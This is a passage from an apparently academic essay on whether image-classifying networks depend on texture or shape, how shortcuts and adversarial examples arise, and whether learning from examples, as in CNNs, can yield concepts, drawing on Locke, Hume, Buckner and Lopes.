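Conflict images tell us little about what a network needs in order to recognise an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also found faults in the images and in how people were tested. The "texture" for bottles, for instance, was a picture of many bottles, each with its own outline. Style transfer applied the texture to the background as well as the object, so texture covered more of the image than shape did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

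Burgert and colleagues instead took 800 photographs in 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, meaning the shape of parts, they used 36 squares, each about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

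| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28 per cent when the researchers shuffled the small squares. People kept 76 per cent after the shuffling. ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent, so a large part of the gap between networks and people comes from training. Other factors also matter, because some other CNNs with up-to-date training, such as EfficientNet, still kept less than 25 per cent.

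These numbers are consistent with the earlier experiment. The network that awards 3 points for texture and 2 for shape would choose texture in every conflict, yet lose no accuracy when someone smoothed the texture away. Burgert and colleagues refute the inference that CNNs need texture because they choose it over shape when the two conflict. They also found that the most important cue depends on the subject. Reducing texture lowered accuracy a lot for satellite and aerial pictures, where a category may be a field or a residential area, while removing colour had that effect for most of the medical collections.

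Their test has weaknesses too. Most of the 800 photographs were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so they may be unrepresentative. Shuffling squares creates straight edges that were not in the scene, and a network may fail because of these edges rather than the lost shape. The biggest problem is that the transformations differ in strength. In a check with nearly the same settings, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depends on both cues equally would therefore probably do worse on the shuffled images.

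### Making the comparison fair

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to identify the shape in some of the blended images and the texture in others. Agreement among people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This casts some doubt on the 95.9 per cent figure, since people may have chosen the shape in many images because they could not identify the texture.

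The ratio also does not show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8 per cent of the images and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent. The original test considers only 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat" when "rabbit" is not among the options. When Kim and colleagues allowed all the categories, CNNs on average named the shape in 4 per cent of the blended images and the texture in 21 per cent, so most of their answers fitted neither cue.

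Kim and colleagues built a new test from ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. They presented the cues in as pure a form as they could, and scored a network by where the correct label came in its full ranking of the categories:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 on three images would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Texture preference is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old images.

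Kim and colleagues consider the new figure more faithful. But it seems to measure how well a network can classify with each cue alone, not which cue prevails when the two conflict. In the network with 3 points for texture and 2 for shape, either cue alone is enough to put the right label first. Both sensitivities would therefore be 1 and the texture preference 0.5, even though texture would decide the label whenever the cues conflicted. The researchers also chose the categories so that one of the two cues would be easy to recognise. A result near 0.5 with hourglasses and strawberries does not show how much a network relies on shape or texture when it classifies a cat.

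Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) address the unequal strength of the transformations in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that measures of shape or texture loss are not on a common scale. For example, shifting a picture by five pixels sharply lowers the usual measures of preserved shape, although anyone can still see what the picture shows. So they measured how much harder each transformation makes it to tell the categories apart.

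First they described every picture by a fixed list of numbers, computed with hand-designed formulas instead of a trained network. From the unaltered pictures they then worked out which combinations of these numbers best separate the 16 categories. Let $S_B$ be the spread between the categories, which adds up the squared distance of each category's average from the overall average, multiplied by the number of pictures in the category. Let $S_W$ be the spread within the categories, the sum of each picture's squared distance from its own category's average. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is

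$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}},\qquad J=\frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

The researchers add a tiny constant to $S_W$ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose two cats have values 1 and 3, and two dogs have values 7 and 9. The averages are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5, so $S_B$ is 36, $S_W$ is 4 and $J$ is 9. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 6 and 8, $S_B$ falls to 16 while $S_W$ stays at 4. Then $J$ is 4, and the SDI is 1 − 4/9, or about 0.56. A transformation that leaves $J$ unchanged has an SDI of zero.

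Jiang and colleagues reduced texture by blurring pictures and disrupted shape by warping them as if they were printed on rubber. They varied the strength of both changes and compared blurred and warped pictures with similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. They conclude that CNNs depend more on texture than on shape under these transformations, contrary to Burgert and colleagues' findings.

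Something other than the matching may have reversed the result. Jiang and colleagues also report one blur setting and one warp setting that they did not match, and even without matching, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy to blurring. ResNet-50 kept 64 per cent of its accuracy under the blur and 72 per cent under the warp, and only EfficientNet lost more to warping. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffled squares with warping, which creates no false edges, and this change may explain as much of the reversal as the matching does. Equal SDI means equal damage only as measured by hand-designed formulas, which may miss information that a network depends on. The researchers limit their conclusion to the transformations, models and pictures they used.

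Part of the disagreement is about where texture ends and local shape begins. Blurring removes the grain of the fur, but it also softens the fine contours of an ear. In the check by Jiang and colleagues, the blur reduced one of the two measures of preserved shape to 0.57 of its original value. Some of what they count as dependence on texture could therefore be dependence on small contours, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. The evidence best supports the view that a CNN with standard ImageNet training depends on small-scale detail more than people do, and that different training can make this difference much smaller. It is still unclear whether that detail is mainly texture or contour.

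### Shortcuts that pass the test

A network can do well on ImageNet using small-scale detail alone. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) altered a ResNet-50 so that it scores each small patch of a picture separately and then averages the scores. The resulting model, BagNet, does not use the positions of the patches, so in principle a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle would. With patches 33 pixels square, in pictures 224 pixels square, BagNet included the correct label among its five highest-scoring labels 87.6 per cent of the time. Patches 17 pixels square were enough to match AlexNet's accuracy.

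This proves that a network can score well on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together, but not that ordinary CNNs don't use such information. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16's category scores correlated closely with BagNet's, at 0.88, and that its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent when they scrambled pictures into texture. But the scrambling algorithm preserves statistics of features inside a CNN, so it may have kept exactly the information that VGG-16 uses. They also found that distant parts of a picture affected each other's contribution more in deeper and more accurate networks. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on the repainted ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had the correct label among its top five predictions for 79.0 per cent of the pictures, compared with 48.9 per cent for a BagNet with 33-pixel patches. An ordinary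 CNN can evidently combine information over longer distances when the training pictures require it.

Since BagNet scores every patch separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most towards a label. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera. The fingers are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task.

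One well-known shortcut is a copyright tag that appeared near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs for testing classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed that one classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the PASCAL VOC contest's organisers and participants had overlooked the tag for many years.

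The classifier that recognized horses by a label on the photograph was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that starts from hand-designed features, although people often tell the story about neural networks. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a CNN, whose answers hardly changed when they removed the label. The two scored almost the same on horses, 80.45 and 81.60 on the contest's measure, so no one could have told from the scores that one of them relied on the label.

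The CNN also used a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the researchers padded each training picture by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this mostly produced smooth blue strips, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the answer. They found it by having a program sort the heat maps for a whole category into groups. They then changed the padding, and the network's output changed a great deal. Duede objects that heat maps are open to many readings, but the result of this intervention doesn't depend on how anyone reads them.

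Such classifiers are nicknamed after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that careful examination showed Hans was responding to slight facial expressions of his questioners. He had passed every ordinary test because the questioner was always in view, but he could not answer when he saw no face.

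A network that relies on a shortcut can still do well when tested on new pictures. Researchers usually draw the test pictures at random from the same collection as the training pictures, so both sets contain the same accidental regularities.

Chest X-rays make a good hypothetical example, because hospitals may mark their images in different ways. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. In the first, 90 per cent of the patients have pneumonia, and in the second, 10 per cent. Each hospital puts its own mark in the corner. A network that has learned nothing about lungs could answer "pneumonia" whenever it detects the first hospital's mark and "healthy" whenever it detects the second's. If $\hat y_m$ is its answer to mark $m$, its expected accuracy is

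$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\hat y_m\mid m)=0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.9=0.9$$

A random test set has nearly the same proportions of marks and illnesses as the training set, so the network will also score about 90 per cent on it. A third hospital might use the same mark as the first, but only 10 per cent of its patients might have pneumonia. The network would classify all of them as ill and be right for about one in ten. Even in the first hospital, it could not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, which is what a doctor would need it to do.

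Pictures from another source are therefore a much harder test. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, describe an early collection in which fish were easy to detect because only their pictures had water in the background. They also describe an object-detection network tested on a computer-generated room. As the researchers moved the virtual camera, the network's score for detecting the same sofa varied between 0.1 and 1.0, perhaps because its training pictures favoured certain viewpoints. But a second source helps only if it lacks the regularity the network relied on, and fish photographed in another lake would still have water behind them.

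It is not always clear whether a cue is properly connected to an object. Water is not part of a fish, but fish live in water, so a person who glimpses a blurred shape under the surface will reasonably guess that it is a fish. It is just as reasonable for a network to give water some weight. The problem arises when the network relies only on water and so misses a fish on a kitchen table. By this standard, texture is hardly ever a shortcut for recognising animals. Fur is part of a cat, and relying on it misleads the network only when someone alters an image to give the cat an elephant's skin.

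### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are harder to classify, because the features involved may be invisible to people. An attacker makes one in much the same way as a feature visualisation, but starts from a photograph and looks for the small change that most raises the score of a wrong category. A network with a single layer shows why a tiny change can be enough. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight by an amount $\varepsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, the score rises by

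$$\Delta s=\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.0001 and $\varepsilon$ is one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change nobody would notice. If every number moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 15. If the directions were random instead, the effects would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by only about 0.04. This is why ordinary noise seldom has the effect of a deliberate attack. Tiny effects can add up in a similar way in deep networks, although these are not simple sums.

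*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that such errors result from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can destroy or reverse. For a choice between cat (label $y=+1$) and dog ($y=-1$), a feature $f$ is predictive if $y\,f(x)$ is positive on average over pictures $x$. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the most harmful small change to each picture. Suppose that $f$ averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift it by 0.5 either way. The feature is predictive, because the average of $y\,f(x)$ is 0.1, but it is not robust, because the attacker can lower that average to −0.4. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use the feature anyway, because nobody attacks the training pictures.

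The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers altered pictures so that a trained network would misclassify them, then gave each picture the matching wrong label. For example, a photograph of a dog with an invisible alteration towards "cat" was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network could classify ordinary, unaltered photographs. It could only have learned this from the alterations, so the alterations towards "cat" must contain patterns that occur in real photographs of cats.

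*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but occur together with meaningful ones, as the fine texture of a cat's fur might occur with the outline of its ear. These features may be less alien than they appear. Other non-robust features respond to artefacts of the dataset that, like the copyright tag, have nothing to do with the meaningful features, but these artefacts are invisible to people.

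Predictive features in the data may not explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use them and seem to be weaknesses of one particular set of weights. Examples that exploit features in the data should tend to fool other networks trained on the same data, while adversarial bugs may not.

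The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some of the predictive patterns may be artefacts of the way deep networks process pictures. Red eyes in flash photographs are a familiar example of an artefact, caused by the flash lighting up the back of the eye. Someone who knew nothing about cameras might draw false conclusions about the colour of people's eyes, but someone who knew how a flash works could still use the redness to find eyes in a photograph. If Buckner is right, the experiment with the wrong labels shows that the patterns predict "cat", but not that they are properties of cats that a biologist could study. The two suggestions are compatible, because a pattern can be both an artefact and a good predictor.

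If a network uses a real regularity that people cannot see, that alone is not a good reason to say it fails to understand. Bees use ultraviolet markings on petals to find nectar, and they are not mistaken about flowers when they do. Unlike the hospital's mark, many non-robust features work well on new photographs as long as nobody tampers with them, so the objection cannot be that they fail in practice.

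A better reason is that the pattern can change so easily while the animal stays the same. An attacker can reverse the pattern by changing each pixel slightly, and the photograph still plainly shows a cat. If the network's task is to say what is in the picture, its new answer is wrong. But people also rely on signs that can be present without the things they indicate. A good wax apple will fool anyone at a distance. Someone who picks it up can discover the mistake because they already distinguish between looking like an apple and being one.

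Standard training does little to teach a network the difference between a cat and a cat-shaped object, whichever cues the network uses. A network with the same shape bias as a person might still label a cat-shaped cushion "cat", and if the training pictures include no such cushions, training will not correct the mistake. So if a network's dependence on patterns people cannot see shows that it does not understand what a cat is, training it to use shape instead will not be enough to make it understand.

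## Whether abstraction from examples yields concepts

A person who can tell a cat from a cat-shaped cushion has a concept of a cat, a general idea that applies to cats of any colour, size or posture. But every cat that a child meets, or that appears in a training set, has a particular colour, size and posture. Abstraction means forming a general category from such differing examples. Empiricists, who hold that knowledge comes from sensory experience, have long relied on abstraction to explain where concepts come from, and their opponents have long objected that nobody could say how it works. CNNs have revived the dispute because they seem to do something like abstraction.

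### Locke's triangle

John Locke described the difficulty in his *Essay* of 1690. The general idea of a triangle has to cover equilateral triangles, whose sides are all equal, and scalene ones, whose sides are all different, but no single triangle can be both. Locke wrote that the idea must be "all and none of these at once", and admitted that such a thing could not exist. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects*, he calls the general and the universal inventions of the understanding rather than features of the world.

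George Berkeley ridiculed the abstract idea of a triangle in 1710. If general ideas were like that, he wrote, children could not chat about their sugar plums and rattles until they had tacked together countless inconsistencies. Berkeley, and later David Hume, argued that we can do without such ideas. Someone who proves that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, on their view, thinks of one particular triangle and lets it stand for all the others, taking care to use no fact about it except that it has three straight sides.

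This moves the problem to how she chooses and uses examples. If the triangle she thinks of has a right angle, she needs a way to know that the proof doesn't depend on it. She also has to pick examples varied enough to represent the whole class. Hume thought the mind's ability to find suitable ideas was something like magic, and that nobody would ever explain it.

### Buckner's transformational abstraction

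In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner argues that CNNs supply the mechanism that Locke and Hume lacked, which he calls transformational abstraction. A filter detects a feature, pooling discards some detail about how it appeared, and the next layer builds more complex features from what remains. Each round removes some nuisance variation, meaning differences that do not matter to the category, such as size, position or camera angle.

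Nuisance variation can easily outweigh the differences that matter. Pixel by pixel, a cat seen from the front may be more like a dog seen from the front than like a cat seen from behind. The bright strip from the first worked example shows how a filter and pooling can reverse such a similarity ranking. The table adds a third patch whose bright area continues to the right-hand edge, making it a step from dark to bright rather than a strip.

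| | One row of pixels | After the filter, the rectifier and pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Strip | 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 0, 21 |
| Strip one pixel to the left | 1, 8, 8, 8, 1, 1 | 0, 21 |
| Step | 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0 |

The distance between two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}$$

In pixels, the strip is 7 away from the step and about 9.9 away from its own shifted copy. After pooling, it is 21 away from the step and 0 away from the copy.

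Each picture is thus a point in a space with one dimension for each of the layer's numbers, and a category is a region of that space. Buckner borrows a comparison from the neuroscientist James DiCarlo and colleagues, who liken the regions for different categories to sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball. The layers gradually smooth the sheets out until a flat boundary can separate them. This suggests a charitable reading of Locke, on which the general idea of a triangle is a region where equilateral and scalene triangles are neighbouring points. A region can contain both without being either, so the idea doesn't have to be an image with contradictory properties.

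Pooling over neighbouring positions makes a network tolerate only changes in position. To tolerate rotation as well, a network might have one filter for upright edges, another for slanted ones, and a unit that passes on the larger of the two results. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of pooling is necessary, and Buckner allows that other operations could have the same effect. Training determines which differences the later layers ignore, and nobody has to give the network a definition. Buckner's main example is the chair. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 1991 that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary pictures. By 2018 several CNNs had reached accuracies of 50 to 70 per cent for chairs in PASCAL VOC 2012, where chairs were the hardest of the 20 categories.

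His answer to Hume is to run the process backwards, from a point in the region to a picture. Pooling loses some information, so a program going backwards has to fill in the gaps with assumptions about what pictures are usually like, as inversion does. Using such assumptions, networks have generated pictures of plausible new chairs, including some halfway between two existing designs.

Buckner treats abstraction as a matter of degree. One representation is more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation in those tasks. The pair 0, 21 is more abstract than the pixels for detecting the strip, but the pixels are the better format for locating it exactly, because position is then no longer a nuisance.

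Buckner claims less for CNNs than his title may suggest. They acquire what he calls subjective category representations, which are one system's way of grouping things. He sets aside concepts in the stricter sense that philosophers take from Gottlob Frege, which different people can share and which have objective standards for correct use. He also doubts whether convolution and pooling alone could detect logical properties, such as the validity of an argument, and thinks a network might need extra components to represent "all" and "some".

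### Two arguments from similarity

In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) argues that if Buckner is right about how CNNs work, they cannot acquire concepts in the strict sense. Lopes takes the arguments from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and from Fodor, and draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine to explain what is missing.

Both arguments depend on content identity, which means that two thoughts have exactly the same content, not just similar content. Logical inference seems to require this. From "every triangle has three straight sides" and "this is a triangle", we can infer "this has three straight sides" only if "triangle" means the same thing in both premises. If the second premise is about triangle-like things, it may be true of a slice of pizza with a curved crust, and the conclusion will be false. Fodor also insisted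 that different people must be able to have exactly the same concept, a condition known as the publicity constraint.

Lopes's example has three objects: a red square, a red triangle and a green triangle. According to the empiricist, someone who sees them can form the concept of red from what the two red shapes share, and the concept of a triangle from what the two triangles share. The regress argument challenges the idea of "what they share":

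1. The red triangle is similar to the red square in one respect, red-likeness, and to the green triangle in another, triangle-likeness.
2. For a network, red-likeness is defined only by its similarity to similarities among earlier inputs.
3. The same is true of triangle-likeness.
4. Those earlier similarities are defined, in turn, by still earlier ones.
5. This continues without end, so the network never arrives at the single property, such as being red, that would hold the group together.

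Husserl thought that every object belongs to many circles of similar objects, and that we cannot tell from similarity alone what distinguishes one circle from another. On this view, adding layers to a network does not help, because each layer only groups the groupings below it.

The circularity argument is shorter:

1. All concepts have content identity.
2. Empiricists, and CNNs, build the content of all concepts out of similarities between individual things.
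3. Similarity presupposes identity, because two things can only be alike in some respect, and it must be the same respect for both.
4. So every explanation of concepts by similarity assumes what it was supposed to explain.

As evidence that CNNs work with similarity, Lopes cites pooling and a passage in which Krizhevsky and colleagues measure how alike two pictures are for AlexNet by the distance between the lists of 4,096 numbers they produce in the last layer before the output. Lopes concludes that such a network represents only what Quine called "half-entities", which are more like water than like cats. We can ask whether there is some here or more over there, but not how many there are or whether this is the same one as before.

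### What makes the red things alike

The second premise of the regress argument is doubtful. Suppose a layer gives each object one number for redness and one for triangularity, so that the red square is (1, 0), the red triangle (1, 1) and the green triangle (0, 1). The red triangle is at distance 1 from both of the others, so distance alone does not favour either grouping. That is Husserl's difficulty in miniature. Now suppose the next layer multiplies redness by $a$ and triangularity by $b$, and training can change both. For two objects that differ by $\Delta r$ in redness and $\Delta t$ in triangularity, the new distance is

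$$d=\sqrt{a^2(\Delta r)^2+b^2(\Delta t)^2}$$

If the labels are colour words, training can end with $a=2$ and $b=0$. The two red objects then coincide, and the green triangle is 2 away from them. Labels for shape can produce the opposite result. After training, the layer multiplies and adds, without comparing a new object with any earlier similarities. The values of $a$ and $b$ determine the respect in which it groups objects. The history of those values begins with the labels and the starting weights and runs through a finite number of training steps.

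The network did not need the concept of red to learn from the labels, although the people who wrote them had it. The training signal need not come from anyone with concepts. If red berries make an animal ill and green ones do not, the animal can learn from the illness to tell them apart. Husserl was right that nobody can state how two things are alike without naming the respect in which they are alike, but that requirement applies to the person making the statement. Similarly, we need the concept of size to explain why a sieve separates stones from sand, but the sieve can separate them without having that concept.

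The calculation assumed redness and triangularity from the start, though. A colour image includes a grid of red values but no grid of triangle values, so a network has to construct that feature. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, argue that abstraction cannot explain the origin of all general representations, because it has to operate on an innate space of fine-grained ones, which might include specific shades of colour. This stops the regress, but it rules out an empiricism on which everything general is learned. Buckner can accept much of this, since he thinks that a mind with no built-in structure would learn nothing, but he would presumably resist calling that structure a set of general ideas.

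More worryingly, training may settle on the wrong respect. Both triangles in the example have slanted edges and the square has none, so a network trained on these three objects could learn to detect slanted edges and then call a diamond a triangle. Adding diamonds to the training set would correct that mistake, but other features would still fit all the examples, just as "dog" and "dog or wolf" fitted the same training history. Lopes is wrong that similarity leaves the respect undefined, because training defines one, but that respect may not be triangularity.

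### Same label, same content?

Similarity, unlike identity, is not always transitive. Suppose three shades of grey have brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and two shades count as similar if they differ by no more than 0.1. The first is similar to the second and the second to the third, but the first is not similar to the third. But if my thought has the same content as yours, and yours has the same content as hers, then mine must have the same content as hers.

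A CNN does not stop at similarity, however. It ends by choosing the category $k$ with the highest score $s_k$, and we can say that two pictures $x$ and $y$ belong together if the choice is the same for both:

$$x\sim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \arg\max_k s_k(x)=\arg\max_k s_k(y)$$

Barring ties, if a network puts A in the same class as B, and B in the same class as C, it also puts A in the same class as C. With a boundary at 0.55, for example, the shades 0.4 and 0.5 fall into one class and 0.6 into the other. Lopes's evidence from AlexNet concerns the layer just before the network chooses a class. Exact matches also occur in lower layers, as when pooling gives 0, 21 for both strips. So if the claim is that a network's states can only be more or less alike, it is false.

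But being in the same state is not enough for having the same content. A coin-sorting machine drops every disc of a certain diameter into the same tray, including foreign coins and metal washers, and the tray means nothing to the machine. Content identity also mattered because concepts take part in reasoning, and in a plain classifier the label "cat" is the last step. Nothing in the network can combine it with "not", "every" or "two". The network may label two photographs "cat", but it cannot represent whether they show the same cat or two different ones. Lopes quotes a similar example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of deep learning. A network can learn to recognise pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter very accurately because they form a category of similar pictures, without having any idea of him as an individual human being. This objection is better than the regress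 and does not depend on it, because a classifier that only outputs labels cannot reason with them, whether or not its categories are exact.

The third premise of the circularity argument, that similarity presupposes identity, is true of networks in a sense that creates no circularity. To calculate the distance between two pictures in AlexNet, a program compares each of 4,096 units' outputs for one picture with the same unit's output for the other. This calculation presupposes the identity of the units, but not of any concept.

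Fodor was arguing against the proposal that people need only have similar concepts of a dog, not the same one. He asked what the similarity would consist in. If the answer is that both concepts involve fur and barking, this answer works only if both people have the same concept of fur. This is a problem for the claim that two separately trained networks share a concept, because unit 17 in one has no special connection with unit 17 in the other. Fodor's argument doesn't show that a single network cannot form a category.

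### Whether people's concepts are exact

The premise that all concepts have content identity is most plausible for concepts like that of a triangle, which has a definition, and less plausible for concepts like that of a chair, which has no agreed one. Buckner follows Ludwig Wittgenstein and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch in thinking that the members of everyday categories resemble each other in overlapping ways, with no single feature common to all. In his later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), he adds that two people can have different conceptions of the same category, and that one person's conception can change over time. If a concept is whatever guides a person's sorting, then two people who disagree about whether a beanbag is a chair do not share the concept of a chair. People would then violate the publicity constraint about as often as networks do.

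Fodor would reply that a concept's content depends on which property in the world the concept is connected to, not on how someone sorts things, so we can both be thinking about chairs even if one of us is wrong about whether beanbags are chairs. This reply protects the first premise of the circularity argument but weakens the second. If he is right, a network could also recognise chairs by similarity without its states being about similarity.

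Logical inference may require less of concepts than Fodor did. Suppose someone reasons that every chair in the hall has a number on it, that this is a chair in the hall, and that it must therefore have a number. She has to mean the same thing by "chair" throughout, but not exactly what her neighbour means or what she meant at the age of five. Lopes considers dropping the logical conditions, since CNNs recognise objects so well without them, but decides against it because concepts obviously enter into logical relations. They do, but a category learned from similar examples could meet the condition if it stayed fixed for the length of an argument.

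### Networks that handle language

Lopes directs the arguments at CNNs, whose inputs are pixels. Words are already discrete units, and they include "not", "every" and "same", so a network trained on language might learn the logical apparatus that an image classifier lacks.

Early image-text models often failed to combine concepts correctly. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critic's commentary on Buckner's book, collects results from 2023 and early 2024. Lewis and colleagues found that CLIP handled descriptions of single objects, such as "red cube", correctly more than 92 per cent of the time. When it had to match colours to two objects, as in "red cube and blue sphere", its accuracy on new combinations was 31.4 per cent. For descriptions in which word order matters, such as "cube behind cylinder", it was zero. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt built a program that searches for sentences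 with different meanings to which CLIP assigns very similar lists of numbers. One pair it found described a table with few cups and a table with many cups. Another described a cup to the left of a bowl and a cup not to the left of it.

The second pair fits Lopes's diagnosis well. A sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, so a system that represents meaning by closeness may put them close together even though they cannot both be true. But the fault may lie in CLIP's training rather than in learning from similarity as such. A network can usually match internet photographs with their captions without having to tell "cube behind sphere" from "sphere behind cube". The commentary concedes that some studies hint at better results with different training data. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, thinks that deep networks have gone a long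 way towards overcoming the limitations of the older networks that philosophers used to argue about.

According to the regress argument, no amount of learning from similarities reaches exact content, even gradually. But suppose a language model writes a long mathematical proof that a separate program checks and accepts. The model has used "every" and "not" correctly at each step. Training may have given it internal states that work as symbols, in which case statistical learning can lead to logic. Or its states may only approximate symbols, in which case correct reasoning does not require exact content identity. Either possibility counts against Lopes's argument. A defender could rightly answer that the model got its discrete units from the people who wrote the training text, and that they had the concepts, but children also get their words from other people.

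### Adding symbols or adding modules

Husserl thought that philosophers should abandon the empiricist theory of abstraction. Lopes prefers to keep CNNs and add a second system. The first system learns from statistics and produces representations that are triangle-like, cat-like or house-like. The second is a language of thought, Fodor's term for mental symbols that combine according to rules. It has predicates, negation, plurals, identity and quantifiers such as "all" and "some". When activity in the first system comes within a certain range of a kind of thing, it settles into the same stable state wherever in that range it started. That state triggers a symbol, such as TRIANGLE, and reasoning operates on the symbol.

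This division of labour has some appeal because it could explain why people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, yet easily conclude that a penguin lays eggs because all birds do. The first system would make the typicality judgement, and the second would make the inference.

However, the proposal relies on an exact match produced without symbols, which Lopes denies to networks. The marble ends up in exactly the same place from many different starting points. The step from the stable state to the symbol is also, in Lopes's phrase, "brute-causal", meaning no reasoning connects them. If a bare causal link with triangles can help give the symbol TRIANGLE its content, Lopes needs to explain why a similar link could not give content to a unit in a network. The second system does clearly add the ability to combine and reason with symbols.

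Buckner's book also adds components, proposing a domain-general modular architecture. He argues that Locke and Hume thought the mind had structure, since they credited it with faculties such as memory and imagination. In his architecture, several semi-independent networks, each with its own wiring or way of learning, play the roles of such faculties. A domain-general module works on any subject, as a memory store can hold any experience, whereas a mechanism that makes an animal dart out its tongue at flies responds to almost nothing else. The modules start without concepts, and simple concepts must first arise from general-purpose transformations of sensory input, such as convolution and pooling. Marcus, by contrast, recommends hybrids in which programmers write symbolic rules and knowledge into the system by hand.

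*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* questions whether the modules do what Buckner needs. One of Fodor's challenges to Hume was to explain why the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food in someone who has often encountered them together. Buckner appeals to networks that generate new pictures of a category, but the paper points out that picturing a bell is not the same as moving from a bell to food. This criticism of the module seems right, although the challenge is not so hard for networks in general, because training on pairs of bells and food changes the weights, which affects what the network does the next time it gets a bell.

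Lopes and Buckner agree that a plain CNN probably cannot do logic. They disagree about whether it would need a language of thought or whether added general-purpose modules could learn to do the same thing. Buckner would like to settle such disputes experimentally, by comparing systems that have abstract knowledge programmed in with systems that must learn it. If the aim is to explain human thought, the learning systems should get roughly the kind of experience people get. A network that needed far more text than anyone could read would be poor evidence about children, but it would still be a counterexample to the claim that learning from examples can never produce concepts fit for logic.

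## Tests with same and different, symmetry and counting

Researchers cannot easily test directly whether learning from examples can produce concepts fit for logic, so they have tested simpler abstractions. They train a network to tell whether two shapes are the same, whether a pattern is symmetrical or how many objects a picture contains, and then test it on unfamiliar shapes. Sameness is a relation that can hold in pictures with no parts in common, such as a picture of two triangles and a picture of two stars. Yet Yuille and Liu compare a deep network's weights to a dictionary of templates, which cannot extrapolate far beyond the patterns in the training set.

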